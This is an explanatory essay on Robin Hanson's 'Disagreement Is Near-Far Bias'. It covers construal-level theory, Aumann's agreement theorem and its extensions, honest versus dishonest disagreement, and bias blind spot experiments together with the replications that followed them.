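# Robin Hanson's "Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias" and why disputes persist

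## Near and far thinking, and why lasting disagreement needs explaining

"Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias" is a short essay by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 14 January 2009. Arjun Panickssery's collection *Our Thinking* reprints it with about twenty of Hanson's other posts. Hanson tried to explain why people go on disagreeing after each side knows the other's view and has heard the reasons for it. He argued that we explain our own conclusions by detailed reasons and other people's by coarse traits. The argument draws on construal-level theory, a social psychology theory of how distance changes the way people think, and on theorems in economics according to which rational people should not disagree in this lasting way.

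### Construal-level theory and Hanson's two lists

Construal-level theory is about psychological distance, meaning how far something seems from oneself. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reviewed the theory in *Science* in 2008 and counted four kinds of distance: time, space, social closeness and likelihood. An unlikely event is distant in the last sense, even if it would happen here and tomorrow. Their central claim is that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant, and that thinking abstractly about a thing makes it seem more distant. Something remote in one way also tends to seem remote in the others.

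In an experiment published in 1998, Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing seven activities, such as moving house, either next year or tomorrow. According to *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats*, a later psychology paper, participants thought of a move next year as "starting a new life" and of a move tomorrow as packing and carrying boxes. The 2008 review collected many similar results. When a guest lecture was months away, its appeal depended more on how interesting it was and less on whether the hour was convenient. Students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when the experiment was further in the future. People described outsiders in more abstract terms than members of their own group and credited them with more stable traits. Hanson accepted these findings as they stood in 2008, but the theory's experiments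 have since failed large replications, including one by Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask and colleagues (2026), reported in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*.

Hanson wrote about the review in "Abstract/Distant Future Bias" on 26 November 2008, during a debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky over sudden AI takeoff. He condensed it into two lists of things that "bring each other more to mind", and later called the two ways of thinking near and far. Near mode is concrete, detailed and dependent on context, while far mode is abstract, sparse and focused on goals, values and stable traits.

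| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | here, now, me and us | there, then, them |
| Events | real, likely and local; departing from the trend | hypothetical, unlikely and global; following the trend |
| Features | concrete, detailed, incidental | abstract, coarse, tied to goals |
| Actions | feasible and safe | desirable and risky |
| Concerns | secondary and local | central, global and symbolic |
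| People | socially close, with unstable traits | socially distant, with stable traits |

The far list also has confident predictions and polarised evaluations, for which Hanson gave no near counterpart.

Hanson inferred a bias from the lists because the items in each go together in the mind, but mostly not in the world. An ordinary day three centuries from now will have as many incidental details as today, and whoever is alive then will be as changeable as our neighbours. But someone who thinks about that day in far mode will still apply the rest of the far list to it. Hanson therefore expected people to be too confident about the distant future, to rely too much on trends and theories, and to neglect variation and feasibility. They would more readily see history as a march toward a global conflict with a united and alien "them" than picture trillions of quirky creatures, not very different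 from us, living mostly in peace in many local cultures. He added that a bias toward a view does not prove the view false.

Hanson draws this inference quickly, and it needs a qualification that he supplied much later. Detail about distant things is often unavailable, and in a 2022 post on the sacred he granted that it makes sense to put more mental effort into what is close. Coarse thinking becomes a bias only when it adds something the evidence does not support, such as confidence or uniformity.

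### Aumann's theorem

Hanson's interest in disagreement came out of economic theory and predates the 2008 post, which was about the future. In economic theory, the starting point on disagreement is a four-page paper by the mathematician Robert Aumann, *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A prior is the set of probabilities a person would hold before having any private information, and a posterior is a probability that takes this information into account. Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they rest on quite different information. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Two people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, reach this state.

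The proof starts with all the situations that Ann and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. Ann's private information divides this set into smaller groups, and her probability for the event must be the same in every group, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. If she knew only that she was somewhere in the whole set, her probability would be an average over the groups, and so the same number. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Since both would be judging the same set from the same prior, their probabilities must be equal.

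Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people first think every bias is equally likely, and then each privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but they will keep revising until their figures match.

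Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and an event that happens in a and d. Ann can tell only whether the state is in the pair a and b or the pair c and d. Bob can tell only whether it is d. In state a, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob cannot rule out c, and in c Ann would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. They can therefore keep disagreeing as long as they stay silent. If Bob says "1/3" and Ann still answers "1/2", he can rule out c, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

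Aumann saw that real people do not behave like this. He wrote that people who respect each other's opinions "nevertheless disagree heartily", and that one might count this as evidence against common priors. He thought the evidence was inconclusive, because people may respect each other's acumen and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

### Disagreement that one can foresee

The theorem describes a conversation that has ended, with everyone's opinion settled and known, but few arguments get that far. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a version that applies at any point during a conversation. Given common priors, a speaker cannot openly tell a listener in which direction the listener's future estimate will differ from the speaker's present one.

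The easy case is the one in which the second person will end up knowing everything the first knows now. Let X be Ann's present probability that it will rain tomorrow, and let Y be the probability Bob will give this evening, when he has all her information and perhaps more. By the law of iterated expectations,

E[Y | what Ann knows now] = X.

Ann's average forecast of Bob's later estimate has to equal her own estimate. With a common prior, his later estimate is the probability she would hold if she had his information. If she expects that better information to lower her estimate, she should already have lowered it.

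Suppose Bob has said 30% and Ann, having heard him, estimates 80%. If she expects Bob to remain near 30% even after he hears all her reasons, then 30% is her forecast of the better-informed estimate, and it should be her estimate too. She does not need to know where he will finish, because the rule only requires her average forecast of his final estimate to match her own. She can stay at 80%, for example, if she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will go to 95% and a 20% chance that he will go to 20%, since 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80. She then thinks Bob will probably finish above her, and the smaller chance that he will finish far below her balances the average.

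Usually Bob will not learn everything Ann knows, and then she may privately expect his estimate to be off in some direction. If she has seen a weather forecast that he has not, she can expect his estimate to be too low. But she cannot announce this and go on expecting it, because Bob would take the announcement into account. Hanson's proof resembles Aumann's. Let Z be Ann's expectation of Bob's later estimate. Over all the situations that common knowledge leaves open, X and Z have the same average, so the difference Z − X averages zero. If it is common knowledge that Z is never below X, the difference is never negative, so it must be zero in every one of those situations. The result still holds if new private information arrives during the conversation.

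People break this rule constantly. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) imagine two witnesses to a speeding car. John first says the car was six years old, and Mary then says three. A real person in Mary's place can predict quite well that John's next estimate will be more than three, though under the rule she should not be able to.

Neither a lack of time nor a lack of brainpower seems to account for this. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2004) proved that honest people do not need to exchange nearly everything they know to reach approximate agreement, though he had guessed that they might. The number of bits they need depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, and does not grow with the amount they know. About a thousand bits will bring two such people within ten percentage points of each other with 90%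 probability. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) considered people who want to reason perfectly but cannot do all the computing. If they agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about the world only if they also agree to disagree about an average error that is the same whatever state the world is in.

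In his 2022 post "On Disagreement, Again", Hanson listed the main conditions for these results, which are that the two people have the same prior, listen to each other, and take seriously what they hear. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found stronger conditions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the two share, that both update it by the standard rule of conditional probability, that people who know something know that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Natural ways of weakening any one of these four conditions allow people with a common prior to agree to disagree. Lederman is unwilling to conclude that scientists who still disagree after decades of argument, or jurors who still disagree after a long trial, are all irrational. Cowen and Hanson, however, argue that a small doubt about whether the other person is honest,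 or has understood, permits only a small difference of opinion. On their view, a gap like the one between 80% and 30% needs a large doubt, and the question becomes why each side doubts the other so much more than itself.

### Where priors come from

Differing priors would explain lasting disagreement. If Ann's prior for rain is 80% and Bob's is 30%, neither learns anything about the rain from the other's figure, and they can repeat their figures forever without changing their minds. The usual argument against such differences, which Aumann took from the economist John Harsanyi, is that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. This argument won't persuade someone who regards priors as brute facts, like tastes.

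Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, took another way and asked what people can believe about how they came by their priors. In the standard models nobody can ask this, since everyone's prior is common knowledge from the start. Hanson added an imaginary earlier standpoint from which a person does not yet know who will get which prior, and he called the probabilities held there a pre-prior. His one requirement, "pre-rationality", is that a person's actual prior should be what the pre-prior becomes on learning which priors everybody received. In symbols, with q for the pre-prior of person i, p for priors and E for any event:

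q_i(E | p_1, …, p_N) = p_i(E).

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree, purely because of their priors, about whether the universe is infinite or finite. Neither can accept that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors whatever the size of the universe. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only where a smaller universe really was more likely, and that the other's prior was linked to the facts only through his own. Ordinary science offers no support for this belief. If optimism were genetic, for example, a brother and sister would inherit their genes through the same random process, which would not depend on whether optimism was warranted.

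Much depends on whether one accepts pre-rationality. A critic can answer that nobody ever occupied the earlier standpoint, and that because all justification starts from some belief, a doubtful origin is not a decisive reason to give up a belief. But the same reasoning would protect beliefs that few people would defend. Hanson imagines someone who is convinced that fleas sing and then learns that the conviction came from an experiment on his brain. Few would tell him to keep it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later commentary, calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right", but a strong reason for common priors if it is right. Hanson later reported in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that his paper on pre-rationality was rejected eight times before publication and cited 17 times in the twelve years after.

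### Whether disagreements are honest

Hanson and his colleague Tyler Cowen had meanwhile avoided the question of which priors are rational by asking whether people who disagree live up to their own standards. In an honest disagreement, by their definition, the disputants respect each other's relevant abilities, and each takes the other's stated opinion to be a best estimate of the truth. They call a disagreement dishonest when it comes mainly from people breaking the standards of rationality that they profess and hold up for others. Most people in such disagreements still believe what they say.

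They tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. People tend to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Combined with the accidents of mood and framing that shape first opinions, this assumption can produce endless disputes. Yet the same people object when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a school administrator favours his own son for an award. Self-deception keeps them from noticing that they hold the kind of self-favouring beliefs they condemn in others.

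Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. Suppose that among two billion people, only one in ten thousand sought the truth and followed these standards, and that each of the two billion had a hundred long conversations. There should then be about a thousand pairs of people with only honest disagreements left. Setting aside cults and fans, they knew of none. There might be such pairs that Cowen and Hanson had not heard of. A more serious weakness is that they infer people's standards from what people complain about. Someone who objects to a biased judge may not accept a theory of priors, and might say that he minds only bias for which there is independent evidence.

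Explanations based on self-favouring priors and self-deception may be right, but they describe the failure to agree without showing how it happens. Most people know that interests and upbringing colour opinions, and would admit that this includes their own. What in their minds keeps them disagreeing with someone equally capable?

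## The 2009 argument: we explain our own views by reasons and other people's by traits

Before he read about construal-level theory, Hanson had already written that people respond to disagreement by looking for a bias in the other person. In a passage that the economics site Econlib (2007) quoted, he wrote that each side in a controversy needs "bias theories" about the other, because if both sides have reasonable people with good reasons, onlookers cannot tell why they should prefer either. He thought people were not critical enough of these theories. A year and a half later, Hanson (2008) wrote in *In bias, meta is max* that our worst bias concerns bias itself. The more people know about biases, the more readily they blame a disagreement on the other person's bias.

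Neither post gave a cause. Hanson proposed one in "Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias" and called it his best account of disagreement so far.

### The argument step by step

Hanson did not number his premises, but there are four:

1. The same thing shows different features from near and from far, and these lead the mind to different conclusions.
2. My own conclusion is near to me, so I see the arguments, analysis and evidence behind it. Yours is far from me, so I see your interests, your background and your biases.
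3. Each of us knows in the abstract that I have interests and a background too, and that you have arguments and evidence.
4. Each of us assumes that we have already allowed for this, when we have not.

Each side therefore discounts the other's opinion too heavily, and the dispute lasts. In this self–other explanation, "near" and "far" describe the person who holds the view, so people can disagree this way even when the topic itself is near, such as the price of bread.

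Hanson imagines an argument about the value of education in which he is well educated and argues for it, while his opponent is not and argues against it. He finds it easy to dismiss the opponent's view as running down something the opponent lacks. It does not seem plausible to him that he is mainly celebrating something he has, because he can see all his own detailed reasons and cannot easily see his opponent's. If he considers his own bias, he admits that his interests might affect his view, but he reasons that he is not so stupid as to have overlooked this and so must have corrected for it already.

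For example, suppose Ann, who has a degree, thinks that a year at university raises a person's earnings by 12%, and Bob, who has no degree, thinks it raises them by 2%. Suppose also that each is typically off by 4 percentage points, mostly because of bias, and that their errors are independent. The best way to combine two such estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error. The weights here are equal, so both should move to 7%.

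But Ann goes over her reasons, looks for signs that her degree has swayed her, and finds hardly any. She decides that her figure is now good to within about 1 point, while Bob's is still off by 4. Her weights become 1 and 1/16, and her new estimate is

(12 × 1 + 2 × 1/16) / (1 + 1/16) ≈ 11.4.

Bob reasons in the same way and arrives at 2.6. Each has moved about half a point instead of five, and each can sincerely say they allowed for both bias and the other's opinion. Their only mistake is to think that looking for a bias has reduced their error from 4 points to 1. When they exchange their new figures, each sees that the other has hardly moved and can attribute that to bias too.

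Hanson's argument depends on its fourth premise, that people wrongly believe they have already corrected for seeing their own reasons more vividly than other people's. A driver who knows that the wing mirror makes cars look farther away than they are can allow for it and change lanes safely. In the same way, Ann could see her own reasons vividly and Bob's only faintly, and still give his estimate half the weight, because she knew that her view of the two was lopsided. The third premise grants that she knows this, so the argument needs the fourth to explain why she doesn't correct for it.

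In earlier work, Cowen and Hanson had blamed typical disagreements partly on each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. The mistake in the education example doesn't require anyone to hold that belief openly. Ann may think that Bob is as clever as she is and started out just as prone to bias, yet still favour herself because she assumes that only she has corrected for it.

### Objections from the post's readers

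Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that the argument explains why people give others' estimates less weight than their own, but not how those estimates came to differ. Hanson agreed and replied that disagreements typically start from different evidence and analyses, and that he was explaining only why they persist.

Yudkowsky also suggested that lasting disagreement is more likely when the source of a belief is hard to communicate. People can share a fact or a document more easily than an intuition, a shift of emphasis, or a choice between two compelling arguments. Hanson accepted this too. It is a more innocent cause of disagreement, since Bob cannot give due weight to a reason that Ann cannot put into words. But Aumann's theorem requires people to exchange only their probabilities, not their reasons. If Bob trusts Ann's judgment, he can learn something from her probability even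 when she cannot defend it. He still needs a reason to trust his own unspoken intuitions more than hers.

A commenter called Vladimir offered such a ground. He argued that people understand their own views from the inside and can revise them when new facts arrive, but a conclusion adopted from someone else is only a fixed copy. He compared adopting one to correcting a weather model by averaging its output with another's. The average may improve today's forecast, but it does almost nothing to improve the model, and the other model has to be consulted again tomorrow. Hanson objected that the other person has the same inside knowledge of the opposing view, so the argument could not justify both of them in keeping their positions. Vladimir conceded this but still maintained that a borrowed conclusion goes out of date once the two stop talking. Hanson answered that it is better to understand why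 a position is good, but that this does not excuse anyone from taking the best position they know of. Vladimir's comparison supports Hanson, because someone with two equally good weather models should use the average for today's forecast, even if both models still need work.

The hardest question came from a commenter, Hal, who asked why people would assume they had taken something into account when they had not. Near and far views may explain why Ann sees her own reasons in more detail, but they do not obviously explain why she thinks she has corrected for this. Hanson referred Hal to his next post, "A Tale of Two Tradeoffs". In the 2009 essay he only asserts that our minds often falsely assure us that we have made the correction, so his argument depends on the premise that construal-level theory supports least.

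Hal added another effect that follows more directly from the theory. If I have a detailed picture of my own mind and a crude one of yours, you will seem easier to understand than I do, so I will tend to think I have grasped your argument and you have missed mine. Hanson agreed that this emboldens people to disagree.

Another reader, whom Hanson addressed as "retired", thought the idea was not new. In *Why People Believe Weird Things*, the science writer Michael Shermer had described an "intellectual attribution bias", by which people attribute their own position to rational reasons and other people's to emotional ones, even when the position is the same. Hanson called this an example of his own idea, and the reader replied that Hanson had it backwards. Shermer plainly described the pattern first, but Hanson added the claim that distance causes it. If he is right, people should credit a sister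 or a close colleague with reasons more readily than a stranger, which Shermer's description does not imply.

### Attribution error, the bias blind spot and naive realism

Psychologists had names for several related ideas, including the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain what other people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Hanson called it a "trivial application" of construal-level theory, and Liberman and Trope's review offered some support for this, such as evidence that people drew stronger conclusions about someone's personality from behaviour that took place far away. But the error concerns how we explain behaviour in general, so people can make it without disagreeing with anybody. They can also make it without believing they have corrected for it.

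Hanson's second premise is closer to what psychologists call the actor–observer asymmetry, the idea that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by lasting traits. Textbooks long treated this as settled. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle found in a meta-analysis of 173 studies that the average effect was close to zero, and zero after he corrected for possible publication bias. For decades, researchers had cited a handful of favourable studies and overlooked many contrary ones. The asymmetry held for negative events but reversed for positive ones.

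This result does not refute Hanson, because the studies mostly contrasted traits with situations, while he contrasts traits with reasons. The asymmetry also held for negative events, and holding an opinion that looks mistaken may count as one. But given this result, nobody can support the second premise by claiming that we generally explain ourselves and others differently.

Naive realism is the assumption that one sees the world as it is, and that other open-minded people will see it the same way. When others disagree, a naive realist concludes that something is wrong with them, usually that they are biased. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself. *Objectivity in the eye of the beholder*, a review article, attributes the blind spot partly to naive realism. Neither idea requires psychological distance, since a naive realist could dismiss a brother's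 opinion as readily as a stranger's.

Pronin, Lin and Ross reported the first studies of the blind spot in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, without using the word "bias", and asked how strongly the students and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. In another class, 30 students compared themselves with their classmates, and the gap was 0.80 points instead of 1.44. Students in the first group also each rated one of their parents, and on average they rated the parents about as biased as themselves and less biased than the average American.

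People found less bias in those closer to them, as Hanson's account would predict, although Pronin and her colleagues did not set out to test distance. There are other explanations. Stanford students may really be less biased than the average American, and most people like to think well of their parents.

A second study by Pronin and colleagues bears on people's assumption that they have already corrected for their own biases. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people overrate themselves in this way, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, 24% said it would rate them less favourably, 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest. Most of them therefore did not correct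 for the bias even after being warned about it. Some may have been right about themselves, though it is unlikely that so many were. The study also does not show that they thought they had made a correction, since they may have thought they never needed one.

The third study comes closest to a real disagreement. Forty students in pairs took a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenters randomly told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student told they had done well thought the test more valid than their partner did, with average ratings of 4.53 and 2.13 out of 7. The students then saw both scores and both opinions, read that people tend to favour tests they do well on, and rated how much each person's score had influenced their opinion. The average rating was 4.30 for their partners and 3.57 for themselves.

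Almost all of this difference came from the successful students, who rated their own bias at 3.67 and their partners' at 5.00. The unsuccessful students saw about as much bias in themselves (3.40) as in their partners (3.60). These results fit well with the half of Hanson's education example in which the person who has the education dismisses the person who lacks it. They fit poorly with the other half, because the argument needs both sides to discount each other. The sample was small, and a second question, about a "self-protective" tendency, produced no significant difference.

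Larger samples have since confirmed the blind spot. *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, lists one replication, by Chandrashekar and colleagues in 2021, with a mixed outcome. People again rated themselves as less biased than others, by one standard deviation (d = −1.00). When 621 Americans rated themselves and then read about the better-than-average effect, only 18% admitted that they had been too generous. The outcome was mixed because the results differed for faults that people can easily notice in themselves, such as procrastination. The Stanford students had not claimed to procrastinate less than their classmates, but people in the larger samples did claim to have fewer such faults than others (d = −0.34).

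The cause of the blind spot is less certain. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, compared three explanations. People who claim to be less biased may be right, they may rely on introspection when judging themselves but not others, or they may be responding to what the experimenter's questions seem to imply. The third explanation received the most support. If it is correct, part of the effect comes from how psychologists ask about bias, and the surveys exaggerate how blind people are to their own bias in an actual argument.

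The introspection explanation would still be the best answer to Hal's question. Pronin (2007) argues that people rely heavily on introspection to assess their own bias, although they tend not to notice when they are biased. Ann searches her thoughts for signs that her degree has swayed her. She would find none whether it had or not, but she takes their absence as evidence that her estimate is sound. She cannot search Bob's thoughts, so she judges him by what usually sways people in his position. This supplies the missing step in Hanson's argument without construal-level theory, so the self–other explanation could hold even if near and far modes had nothing to do with it.

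### When one may still disagree

If feeling that we have corrected for bias is such poor evidence that we have, it is hard to see how anyone can justify continuing to disagree with an equally capable person. Commenters on the 2008 post had raised this problem. Roland asked whether someone who rejects astrology because of known human biases should now think he is as likely to be wrong as the astrologer. Others answered that the astrologer's bias had only been weak evidence, and that the nearly unanimous opinion of experts was much stronger. Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be better to stop asking who is biased and argue about the topic itself. Hanson replied that this has a similar problem, since we know our own arguments better than other people's and naturally find our own more persuasive.

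Hanson had argued in "Reject Random Beliefs", a March 2008 post also reprinted in *Our Thinking*, that someone who wants true beliefs should accept the average belief on any topic unless he has good reason to think that his own belief has better-informed causes than average. Neither an intuitive feeling that his causes are better nor having specific reasons counts, because almost everyone has both.

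*The Anti-Hansonian Heuristic*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, defends a much laxer standard. Its author often disagrees about antitrust with economists who know far more about it than he does, and he does not defer to them. He thinks that if he read everything they have read, he would be more likely to reach a sophisticated version of his present view than to change his mind. He may well be right. But someone whose bias shaped how he read would make the same forecast just as accurately, so we can learn something about the author from his forecast but very little about antitrust.

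Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a longer defence of disagreeing with experts. Hanson reviewed it in *Why Be Contrarian?* and accepted its main argument, that institutions often reward experts for something other than helping us. For example, a driver with a GPS can do better than the official road signs, because officials sometimes place signs to keep traffic away from residents who complain. But this shows only that people can often improve on official advice when they act for themselves. Yudkowsky also thought his readers could often tell which side is right when experts disagree, and the argument does not establish that.

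For that, Yudkowsky relied on differences in what Hanson calls meta-rationality, which means trying to be accurate and understanding how disagreement works. Yudkowsky accepted that two people who trust each other's meta-rationality should come to agree, and said he had learned to avoid disagreeing with two particular associates. He had a much lower opinion of most other people's meta-rationality. He thought he could recognise his own by signs such as knowing Bayes's rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and having practised techniques against bias. He argued that people can know they are awake even though dreamers don't know they are dreaming.

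Hanson granted that such signs might exist, but Yudkowsky had offered no evidence that these ones work in practice, or that they work well enough to justify disagreements as large as his. Picking the right side in a dispute between experts also requires being more meta-rational than the experts, not just more than the general public. Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky's real reason was a belief that he and his associates cared more about the truth, and remarked that many sides in many disputes believe this of themselves. He made an exception for people attempting a major advance, who may do better to assume within their own field that they are unusually rational. For everyone else, he left open how to tell whether they have overlooked signs of their own poor judgment. The 2009 post raises the same problem, since a person who has overlooked such signs will feel just like one who has checked and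 found none.

Hanson gave a partial answer in 2022, in *On Disagreement, Again*. He argued that, among people of similar expertise, someone may disagree with an apparent consensus only if they can identify a particularly strong way in which the topic breaks most people's minds. This requires "specific concrete evidence of strongly broken minds", not just a few weak clues. His example is a night when his wife wakes up, hears him snoring and tells him to turn his head. Half asleep, he often denies snoring because he doesn't remember hearing it and assumes he would have. If she is awake, she can comfortably disagree with him.

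The example is convincing because his wife can tell that he is half asleep without relying on his opinion about the snoring. Hanson's main application lacks such independent evidence. He thinks a strong wish to hold socially approved opinions can break a mind as sleep does, and that this explains many of the disagreements he is willing to have, including those with readers who find his books ugly or demotivating. But here he is explaining other people's conclusions by a coarse trait, which he warned against in 2009. He does add that few of these critics offer concrete evidence against him, and that some people have the opposite fault of embracing too many unpopular ideas, which a critic could use to explain Hanson's own views.

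The same post contains a test that does not rely on introspection. People who disagree with others often believe that they would do better on tests of intelligence, knowledge or rationality. Hanson asks whether they also reliably defer to most of those who would do better than them. Someone who does not is probably being stubborn and should listen to others much more. Ann could apply this test by counting how often she has moved most of the way toward the view of someone with a better record than hers. She would still have to decide whose record is better, and she could be biased about that too, but the count would show whether the corrections she remembers making had ever changed her mind.

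## Whether abstract thinking causes disagreement: Hanson's later posts and the experiments

Hal had asked why people would assume they had corrected for a bias when they had not. Hanson answered in *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, posted on Overcoming Bias the same month, January 2009. He did not mention disagreement in the post, but he gave a reason why minds might deceive themselves. The same reason suggests that people are least accurate about abstract topics, which he later blamed for disagreement.

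### Decisions and social image

Hanson starts from the idea that a social mind must both make good decisions and make a good impression on other people, who judge us partly by what we seem to think. Two separate minds would take a lot of resources to maintain, so a single mind does both jobs and compromises between them. Ideally it would favour accuracy when a decision matters and image when the audience matters, but it is hard to find a low-effort way to tell these situations apart.

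A mind also has to choose how much detail to use. Detailed thinking gives more insight but takes more effort, so it makes sense to save it for what is close, real and likely. Hanson's main point is that the two choices tend to coincide. Our opinions about hypothetical cases or the distant future have few consequences for us, but other people still judge us by them, and they care more about our basic goals than about exactly how we pursue them. Distance can therefore serve as the easy signal for when to use our thinking to manage our image and when to use it to make decisions.

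A mind that cared only about good decisions would keep its near and far thinking consistent, so that its rough estimates matched, on average, the ones it would reach with more detail, but a social mind can gain by letting them differ. Hanson thought this might explain why people value particular foreign-born associates but oppose immigration, or say they care about people in the distant future but save nothing for them. He later added that hypocrisy is hard because it means managing two sets of opinions that differ only where others can't see. A division between near and far thinking would make this easier, and would work better if we didn't notice it. According to Hanson, this is why we assume that our near and far thoughts agree more than they do.

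This only partly answers Hal. It explains why a false sense of consistency would be useful, which is weaker than evidence that we have one. It also concerns a different kind of inconsistency from Ann's in the earlier example. The explanation is about one person's near and far thoughts on the same question, whereas Ann wrongly thought she had allowed for her own bias when she compared her estimate with Bob's.

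Another doubt among readers of Overcoming Bias was whether dieting, one of Hanson's other examples, fit his account. One reader thought it did not, because dieters know that their short-term and long-term wishes conflict and often talk about it. Another questioned whether near and far thinking use different mental systems, and thought it simpler if the same machinery does both, with more or less information and effort. Hanson replied in the comments that he expected "a continuum of systems for varying levels of detail". A commenter objected that learning always starts with little detail and adds more, so the mind would have to keep passing memories from one part of the brain to another. A continuum also weakens Hanson's argument somewhat, since the post had referred to distinct brain regions and used the division between them to explain how people manage to be hypocrites.

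One reader connected the idea to disagreement by citing research on deliberation, which had found that people's views become more extreme after they talk with like-minded people. One would expect this if they were using far mode to prove their values to each other, whereas exchanging details should make their views better informed. Hanson came to hold a similar view.

### Other people's opinions as detail

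In *Others' Views Are Detail* (July 2010), Hanson quoted his 2009 account and wrote that new data suggested "a different view". The data came from four experiments on organ donation, euthanasia, illegal immigration and universal health care by the psychologist Alison Ledgerwood and her colleagues. When people thought about one of these issues concretely, their opinions shifted toward those of a stranger whose view they happened to learn. When they thought about it abstractly, the stranger had less influence, and their opinions followed the ideological values they had reported earlier. The researchers got this result both by varying how far in the future the issue lay and by putting people directly into a concrete or abstract frame of mind. It held for voting intentions as well as general attitudes.

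Hanson tentatively suggested that we see our core values and explicit reasons as the big influences on our opinions, and other people's opinions as incidental detail. On this view, because we pay attention to detail in near mode but not in far mode, we listen to other people on small matters, such as whether there is another tree over there, and ignore them on big ones. He allowed that it may make sense to protect one's values from strangers, but he thought that on questions of fact most people hugely underestimate how much information other people's opinions contain.

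The experiments support the first half of this better than the second. Attitudes to euthanasia depend heavily on values, and someone who sticks to their values when a stranger disagrees has not made a factual error. It is also unclear whether people who moved toward the stranger's view were wiser, since one unknown person's opinion is weak evidence about health care policy. A reader called Tim had apparently suggested that people resist persuasion because they fear manipulation, and Hanson asked whether this fear was more relevant on big topics. It may well be, because more people have something to gain from changing my vote than from misleading me about a tree.

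Hanson went further in *Disagreement Is Far*, which opens by claiming "yet more evidence" that far modes of thought cause disagreement. The post is undated, but it quotes a BBC column that Mind Hacks reprinted in *The best way to win an argument* (2014). Mind Hacks published the reprint on 26 May 2014 and described the column as the previous week's, so Hanson cannot have written his post before 19 May 2014.

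The column described an experiment in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013). Americans first stated their views on disputed policies, such as sanctions on Iran and ways of limiting carbon emissions. One group then gave reasons for their views, while the other explained, step by step, how the policy would work. Those who gave reasons remained as convinced as before. Those who explained how the policy would work became more moderate and thought they understood it less well. Hanson's only comment was that "why" evokes a far mode and "how" a near one.

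One commenter found it unclear which kind of thinking was near and which was far. The commenter suggested that people who answer "why" may just be repeating what they have learned to say, which seemed near, and that people who soften their views may be reflecting on their ideals, which seemed far. Hanson's labels do follow construal-level theory, which treats the purpose of an action as more abstract than the means. But the reasons people list can be concrete, since someone could oppose a carbon tax because of last winter's heating bill.

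Another difficulty is that giving reasons did not make anyone more extreme. The experiment therefore suggests that near thinking reduces extremity, but it doesn't show that far thinking causes extremity unless people were already in far mode when they arrived. Fernbach and his colleagues had a simpler explanation, which is that people think they understand policies better than they do and become less sure of their positions when they try to explain the details and fail.

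### Failed replications of the policy experiment

Later studies have cast doubt on whether explaining a policy moderates people's views. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the comparison between explaining and giving reasons with 306 people and then with 405, and repeated another of the original experiments with 343. They had registered their plans in advance, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. People again felt they understood the policies less after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become less extreme.

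Walker and colleagues (2023) found the opposite of the original result. According to the summary in FORRT's replication catalogue, people took more extreme positions when they put their understanding of a policy into words. The catalogue's entry on the original experiments lists both this study and Crawford and Ruscio's as failed replications.

Thinking closely about how a policy works can therefore make people feel more ignorant without changing what they want. This removes most of the evidence in "Disagreement Is Far". Even if the replications had succeeded, they would have been indirect evidence about persistent disagreement. They measured how extreme each person's position was, not whether two people who knew each other's views came to agree.

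### Two explanations with different advice

Hanson's self–other explanation of 2009 depends on the distance between me and the person who disagrees with me, while his later abstract-topic explanation depends on the distance between both of us and the topic. He also classifies reasons differently in the later posts. In 2009 he described my arguments and evidence as near and detailed, and the other person's opinion as looking coarse to me, but in 2010 he described my explicit reasons as big and central and the other person's opinion as the detail. Both descriptions could be true, because the first is about how I explain the other person's opinion and the second is about how much weight I give it, but Hanson did not reconcile them in either later post.

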